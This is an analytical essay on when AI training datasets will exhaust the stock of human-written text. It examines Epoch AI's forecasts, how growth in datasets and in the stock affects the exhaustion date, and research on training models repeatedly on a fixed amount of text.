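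The dates in the first row have already passed. This doesn't rule out a stock of 100 trillion tokens, because the dates were calculated by assuming that datasets kept growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. That growth is hard to check because several leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets.

Epoch AI is also more optimistic about images, video and audio than it was in 2024. It now writes that they might increase the stock tenfold or more, depending on how they are converted into tokens, and that this would allow datasets to grow until 2030. In the simplified calculation, a tenfold increase adds log 10 / log 2.7 = 2.3 years. This moves the middle date from 2027.4 to 2029.7, close to Epoch AI's date, even if the stock doesn't grow otherwise.

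Assuming a tenfold increase instead of a threefold one delays exhaustion by a further 1.2 years at this rate of dataset growth, about five times the delay from 10% stock growth. The tenfold figure is no better established than the threefold one, since nobody has shown that a token of video improves a language model as much as a token of text. Epoch notes that models still do worse on questions about images than on comparable questions about text.

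The report also gives a reason why its growth factor of 2.7 may be too high. Developers now use more computation for reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. This takes little human-written text. By one estimate, DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own. If more computation goes into this kind of training, Epoch expects the human-written part of datasets to grow more slowly. Exhaustion would then come later, and the stock would have more time to grow, which would delay exhaustion further.

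### Forecasts that repeat Epoch's

Many other publications give exhaustion dates, but their agreement is weak evidence when they share a source. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, a feature in *Nature*, reports that training datasets are more than doubling each year and will match the stock around 2028. Jones credits this projection to Epoch AI but describes it as a forecast about the typical training dataset, whereas Epoch compares the stock with the largest dataset. Typical datasets are smaller and would take longer to match the stock.

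*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also cites Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032, describing it as the period in which high-quality public text will run out. But that range refers to the much larger effective stock. Epoch's separate forecast for high-quality text, made in 2022, gave a date of 2024.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, has a highlight called "Will Models Run Out of Data?". According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the highlight describes leading researchers' concern about "peak data" and mentions projections of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032. The projections are presumably Epoch's, since its 80% interval covers the same years.

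The passage on data in *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the size of the stock but not the date it will run out. Its figure of 10 trillion tokens equals Epoch's 2022 estimate. Growth of the stock would hardly matter for datasets already close to that limit. If the largest dataset held 8 trillion tokens and grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would reach 10 trillion in three months. If the stock also grew, by 10% a year, the dataset would take eleven days longer to match it.

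The growth rates in Kim and colleagues give a delay of less than three months, but this result also depends on Epoch's figures, because the calculation starts from Epoch's gap of 30.

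## When growth of the stock does matter

If datasets grew by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 2.4, growth of the stock would postpone exhaustion by years rather than months.

The table below applies the formula to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and an effective stock of 300 trillion. It gives the wait in years for several values of the dataset growth factor, G.

| G | Frozen stock | 5% stock growth | 10% stock growth | Delay from 10% growth |
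|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 12.7 |
| 1.1 | 22.2 | 45.6 | never | no limit |

On a log scale, a stock that grows 10% a year grows 36% as fast as the dataset at G = 1.3, compared with 11% at G = 2.4. At G = 1.21, the square of 1.1, datasets take twice as long to catch up with the stock as they would if it didn't grow. If datasets and the stock both grow 10% a year, the stock stays 8.3 times as large as the largest dataset, so datasets never catch up.

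At G = 1.3, the size of the stock still matters more than its growth, but by a smaller margin. With 5% stock growth, increasing the stock from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens lengthens the wait from 4.8 to 15.6 years. That is a little over twice the effect of raising stock growth from zero to 10%, compared with more than five times in the 2024 forecast.

### What could slow the growth of datasets

Under compute-optimal training, a G of 1.3 means training computation grows only 1.7-fold a year (1.3 squared), compared with about fivefold in recent years.

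The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a slowdown of about this size. It argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so matching the progress of the six years since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Fivefold annual growth, slowed three to four times on a logarithmic scale, becomes growth by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, which would make G 1.2 to 1.3.

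But the essay also expects developers to have used the available natural text by then. At G = 2.4, the largest dataset passes 300 trillion tokens in late 2027, so the slowdown would come too late to delay exhaustion. It would matter if datasets grew somewhat more slowly before it. If they doubled every year until the start of 2028, reaching 234 trillion tokens, and then grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, they would match a fixed stock at the end of 2028 but a stock growing 10% a year only at the start of 2031. Stock growth would then delay exhaustion by two years, even though datasets had grown quickly until 2028, because the delay depends mainly on how fast datasets are growing when they catch up with the stock.

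Growth in computation may slow, partly because training runs can't keep getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months probably make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in computation would fall from a factor of 5 to 3.6, and G would fall to 1.9. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

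Finance may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather fund tenfold steps and check the returns after each, but every step takes longer to plan and build than the last. A tenfold step every two years gives a G of 1.8, but one every four years gives only 1.3.

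The leading companies have also been expanding faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they can do this only while other users hold much of the world's AI computing power. Once the leading companies hold most of it, their growth depends on total chip production. Epoch notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster production would require dramatic economic changes.

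Electricity could have a similar effect. In its 2024 analysis of scaling, Epoch AI expected power to become the first limit, followed by chip production. It estimated that by 2030 a company could obtain 2 to 45 gigawatts for a training run spread over several sites, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. If training runs grew from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations to the bottom of that range by 2030, computation would roughly double every year and G would be 1.4.

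Developers could also move computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning, such as reasoning training, which needs little new human text. If total training computation still grew fivefold a year, pre-training's share would have to fall by about two-thirds every year to bring G down to 1.3. A share that started at 90% would be under 4% after three years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the share would need to fall by a third each year. A moderate shift towards reinforcement learning could therefore produce the slow case if combined with a chip shortage, but is unlikely to on its own.

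Epoch AI expects computation, investment and data to keep growing exponentially until 2030. Its report *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why this growth might not continue. If one of these slowed the growth of datasets to a factor of 1.3 a year, the growth of the stock would have a large effect on the exhaustion date. But the date would also matter less to developers, because a lack of money, chips or electricity would limit them long before they ran short of text.

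### The image forecast of 2022

Epoch has published one forecast in which datasets grew slowly. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues also projected when models trained on images would exhaust the world's supply of them. The largest image dataset held about 3 billion images, and image datasets had doubled only every 41.5 months, which makes G about 1.22.

The team estimated the supply of images partly from uploads to popular platforms. It counted each second of YouTube video as one image and assumed that 10 to 50% of the footage was usable, which gave 120 to 620 billion images a year. For social media, it divided the number of pictures people shared each day by 5 to 15, because people share the same picture several times. That added 170 billion to 1 trillion images a year. The team assumed that uploads rise with the number of internet users, so the stock of images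 grows about as fast as the stock of text in the users model, 8% a year.

A stock of roughly 4 trillion images would be about 1,400 times as large as the largest dataset. Datasets would take 36 years to catch up with the stock if it stayed fixed, and nearly 60 if it grew 8% a year. Ordinary growth adds more than 20 years here, compared with a few months in the text forecast, because the gap is much larger and the stock grows more than a third as fast as the datasets on a logarithmic scale.

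This calculation implies a wait of nearly 60 years from 2022, which would end around 2081. The published dates are much earlier. The projection from the historical trend has a median of 2046 and a 90% interval from 2037 to 2063. The projection based on computation has a median of late 2038 and an interval from 2032 to 2050.

Part of the difference comes from assuming constant 8% growth, which would make the stock 90 times larger by the time of the crossing. The team instead expected growth to slow to 1% by 2100, the same slowdown it expected for text. If growth falls linearly from 8% to 1%, the wait is 50 years.

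Faster growth in datasets explains most of the rest. With the same slowing growth in the stock, image datasets would have to double about every 16 months to exhaust it in late 2038. That is plausible in the projection based on computation, because developers of image models were using far less computation than they could have afforded. The median of the historical projection is harder to explain, because exhaustion in 2046 requires datasets to double every 22 months, almost twice as fast as the reported trend. The simulation probably gave considerable weight to faster growth rates, and the median may exclude runs in which datasets exhaust the stock very late or never.

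The size of the stock is also in doubt, because the paper's median for images lies outside its uncertainty interval. At constant growth rates, doubling the stock would postpone exhaustion by 3.5 years if the stock did not grow and by 5.6 years if it grew 8% a year. An error in the starting gap also shifts the exhaustion date more when demand grows slowly.

At the dataset growth rates that match the published medians, growth of the image stock delays exhaustion by about four of the 23 years in the historical projection and about two of the 16 years in the other projection. Both delays are still much longer than the delay for text in the 2024 forecast.

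### Ten million paid writers

The stock could also grow faster if people wrote much more. Villalobos and colleagues consider a case in which ten million people are paid to write and produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, or between a sixth and a half of all the text people uploaded to the internet in 2024.

How much this delays exhaustion depends on the quality of the writing. If developers filter it and repeat it like ordinary web text, the 510 trillion raw tokens that shrink to an effective stock of 300 trillion provide the conversion rate. The writers then add about 51 trillion effective tokens a year. Starting from the 2024 example, with a dataset of 10 trillion tokens and no other growth in the stock, exhaustion comes when

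10 × 2.4^T = 300 + 51 × T

The solution is a T of 4.5 years instead of 3.9, so the writers delay exhaustion by about eight months.

Paid writers could presumably produce better text than the average web page. If developers can use every word and train on it three times, the writers add about 260 trillion effective tokens a year, which nearly doubles the stock in the first year. The stock then runs out after 6.0 years, a delay of about two years. By then the writers have produced more than five times the original effective stock.

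Both results assume an extraordinary pace of work. Seventy trillion words a year is 7 million per writer, which means typing 60 words a minute without pausing, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A footnote in the 2022 version of the paper gives a more realistic rate, in which a professional writes a 100,000-word book in half a year. At that pace, ten million writers would produce 2 trillion words a year, and even three passes over all of it would delay exhaustion by less than six weeks.

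Companies might be able to afford the scheme. At an assumed wage of $20,000 a year, the annual payroll would be $200 billion, about a fifth of what companies now invest in AI each year. But the delay would be small, because the writers would produce the same amount of text each year while datasets would need more and more. If the writers had started in April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3, their web-quality text would have delayed exhaustion by less than six months.

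### After the crossing

The growth rate of the stock accounts for about 1% of the variance in the exhaustion date, but it matters after that date. Once the largest dataset matches the stock, developers can add new human text only as fast as people write it.

Suppose a dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 a year until it reaches the size of the stock, at 300 trillion effective tokens. In the last year before the crossing, it gains 175 trillion tokens. If the stock grows 5% in the following year, the dataset gains 15 trillion, or about 4 trillion distinct tokens read roughly four times each. The dataset had been doubling every nine and a half months, but at 5% growth the next doubling would take 14 years. The uncertainty in g, the stock's growth rate, now matters a great deal, since the doubling would take 35 years at 2% growth and seven years at 10%.

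Villalobos and colleagues projected this slowdown in 2022. In their model, data use follows its trend until it reaches the stock, then slows sharply. They concluded that datasets would eventually stop growing and that progress in AI might slow as a result. Strictly speaking, datasets in their model would keep growing with the stock, though ever more slowly.

The effect on models would be considerable if developers changed nothing else. In experiments with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated how prediction error falls as the amount of distinct text increases. Some error remains however much text a model is trained on, because language is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible error, falls roughly in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.235. By that rule, making a dataset 2.4 times as large removes 19% of the reducible error, while making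 it 5% larger removes only 1.1%. Nobody has tested the rule on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Better training methods could easily contribute more than new writing at this stage. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. They don't know how much of this comes from better use of data. If a tenth of the improvement went directly to reducing the text needed, the gain would be 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, about twice the contribution of 5% stock growth.

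### More computation on the same text

Computation would probably keep growing after the crossing, so researchers have begun to study how to use it on a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues cite 3% yearly growth in web data, which is more precise than the evidence supports. They credit Villalobos and colleagues, who give a range of 0 to 10%, although 3% is the midpoint of that paper's figures for page length and internet users.

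The experiments would be relevant at any growth rate in that range. Kim and colleagues fixed a dataset of 200 million tokens of web text and allowed unlimited computation. The standard approach is to make the model larger and train it for more passes, but both changes eventually worsened predictions on new text because the models began to memorise their training data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

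The team's first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, larger models consistently performed better, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size for the dataset.

The second remedy was an ensemble, in which several models train separately on the same text and then combine their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The next table gives the prediction error (loss) for each approach and how much data the standard approach would need to match it.

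| Approach | Loss | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles, both unlimited | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best single model the team actually trained was worth 2.09 times as much data, and the best ensemble, made of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much. If the ensemble's gain held at the scale of the whole stock, it would postpone exhaustion by a year and a half at G = 2.4. The stock would take 27 years to grow by the same factor at 5% a year.

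But such an ensemble of five models needs about 11,000 times the computation of a compute-optimal model that reads the same text once. Each of the five is 140 times the compute-optimal size and, by the team's rule for ensembles, makes 16 passes over the data. At fivefold yearly growth, developers would take almost six years to increase their computation by that much.

Running five large models for every user would also be expensive, but Kim and colleagues found a way to avoid most of that cost. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

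In a further test, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens and combined, answered 40.6% of test questions correctly on average, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings answered 39.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the original settings were poor for small datasets. Reducing the batch size (the number of tokens processed between parameter updates) raised the score of a model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, without repeating data or combining models.

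Work published in 2026 explains more precisely why repetition stops helping. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, on which the effective stock relies, allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for memorisation:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

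As before, N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first three terms are the usual scaling law, in which error falls with model size and with the number of tokens processed. The last term is a penalty for repetition, which is zero for a single pass. It grows with more passes or a larger model and shrinks with more distinct text. Beyond some point, another pass therefore raises the error overall, and the team recommends using the computation for a larger model instead. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

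Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that following this advice with fixed training settings can still waste computation. On 100 million tokens, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations, then rose as they used more computation. They corrected this by adjusting weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each update) to suit the model and the number of passes, and by adding ensembles. The loss fell to 3.27 with the same computation and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

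They also estimate that an ensemble of two models becomes better than a single model above about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, roughly the usable text behind the effective stock, the threshold is 5.6 × 10³⁰ operations, nearly 30 times the largest run Epoch considers likely to be feasible by 2030. This is an extreme extrapolation, because they fitted the rule to datasets of at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests that developers at the crossing would gain more from larger models and a few more passes than from ensembles.

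A shortage of text may hurt larger models more, though. In the usual scaling law, a smaller dataset raises the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, but Xu and colleagues found a greater increase for larger models. They also tested hiding random words in the input during part of the training to reduce memorisation, and this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. At G = 2.4, that gain would postpone exhaustion by less than four months, but the stock would take more than five years to grow by as much at 5% a year.

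Other teams have looked for ways to get similar gains with less computation, or to add to them. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved 128 versions of a model from two long training runs and combined the best of them, which avoids training each member of an ensemble from scratch. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that training on machine-written paraphrases of the original text improves ensembles further, lowering the estimated limit of their loss by at least 0.12. These gains at least partly add up, so a developer could combine several methods.

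Training for many passes may also take a long time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that, with a pool of 1 billion tokens, repeated training works best with smaller batches than developers normally use. Smaller batches leave less work to divide among chips at any moment, so adding chips shortens the run less. If this also holds for the largest models, the nine-month limit on training runs could restrict how much developers gain from repeating text, even when they have enough chips.
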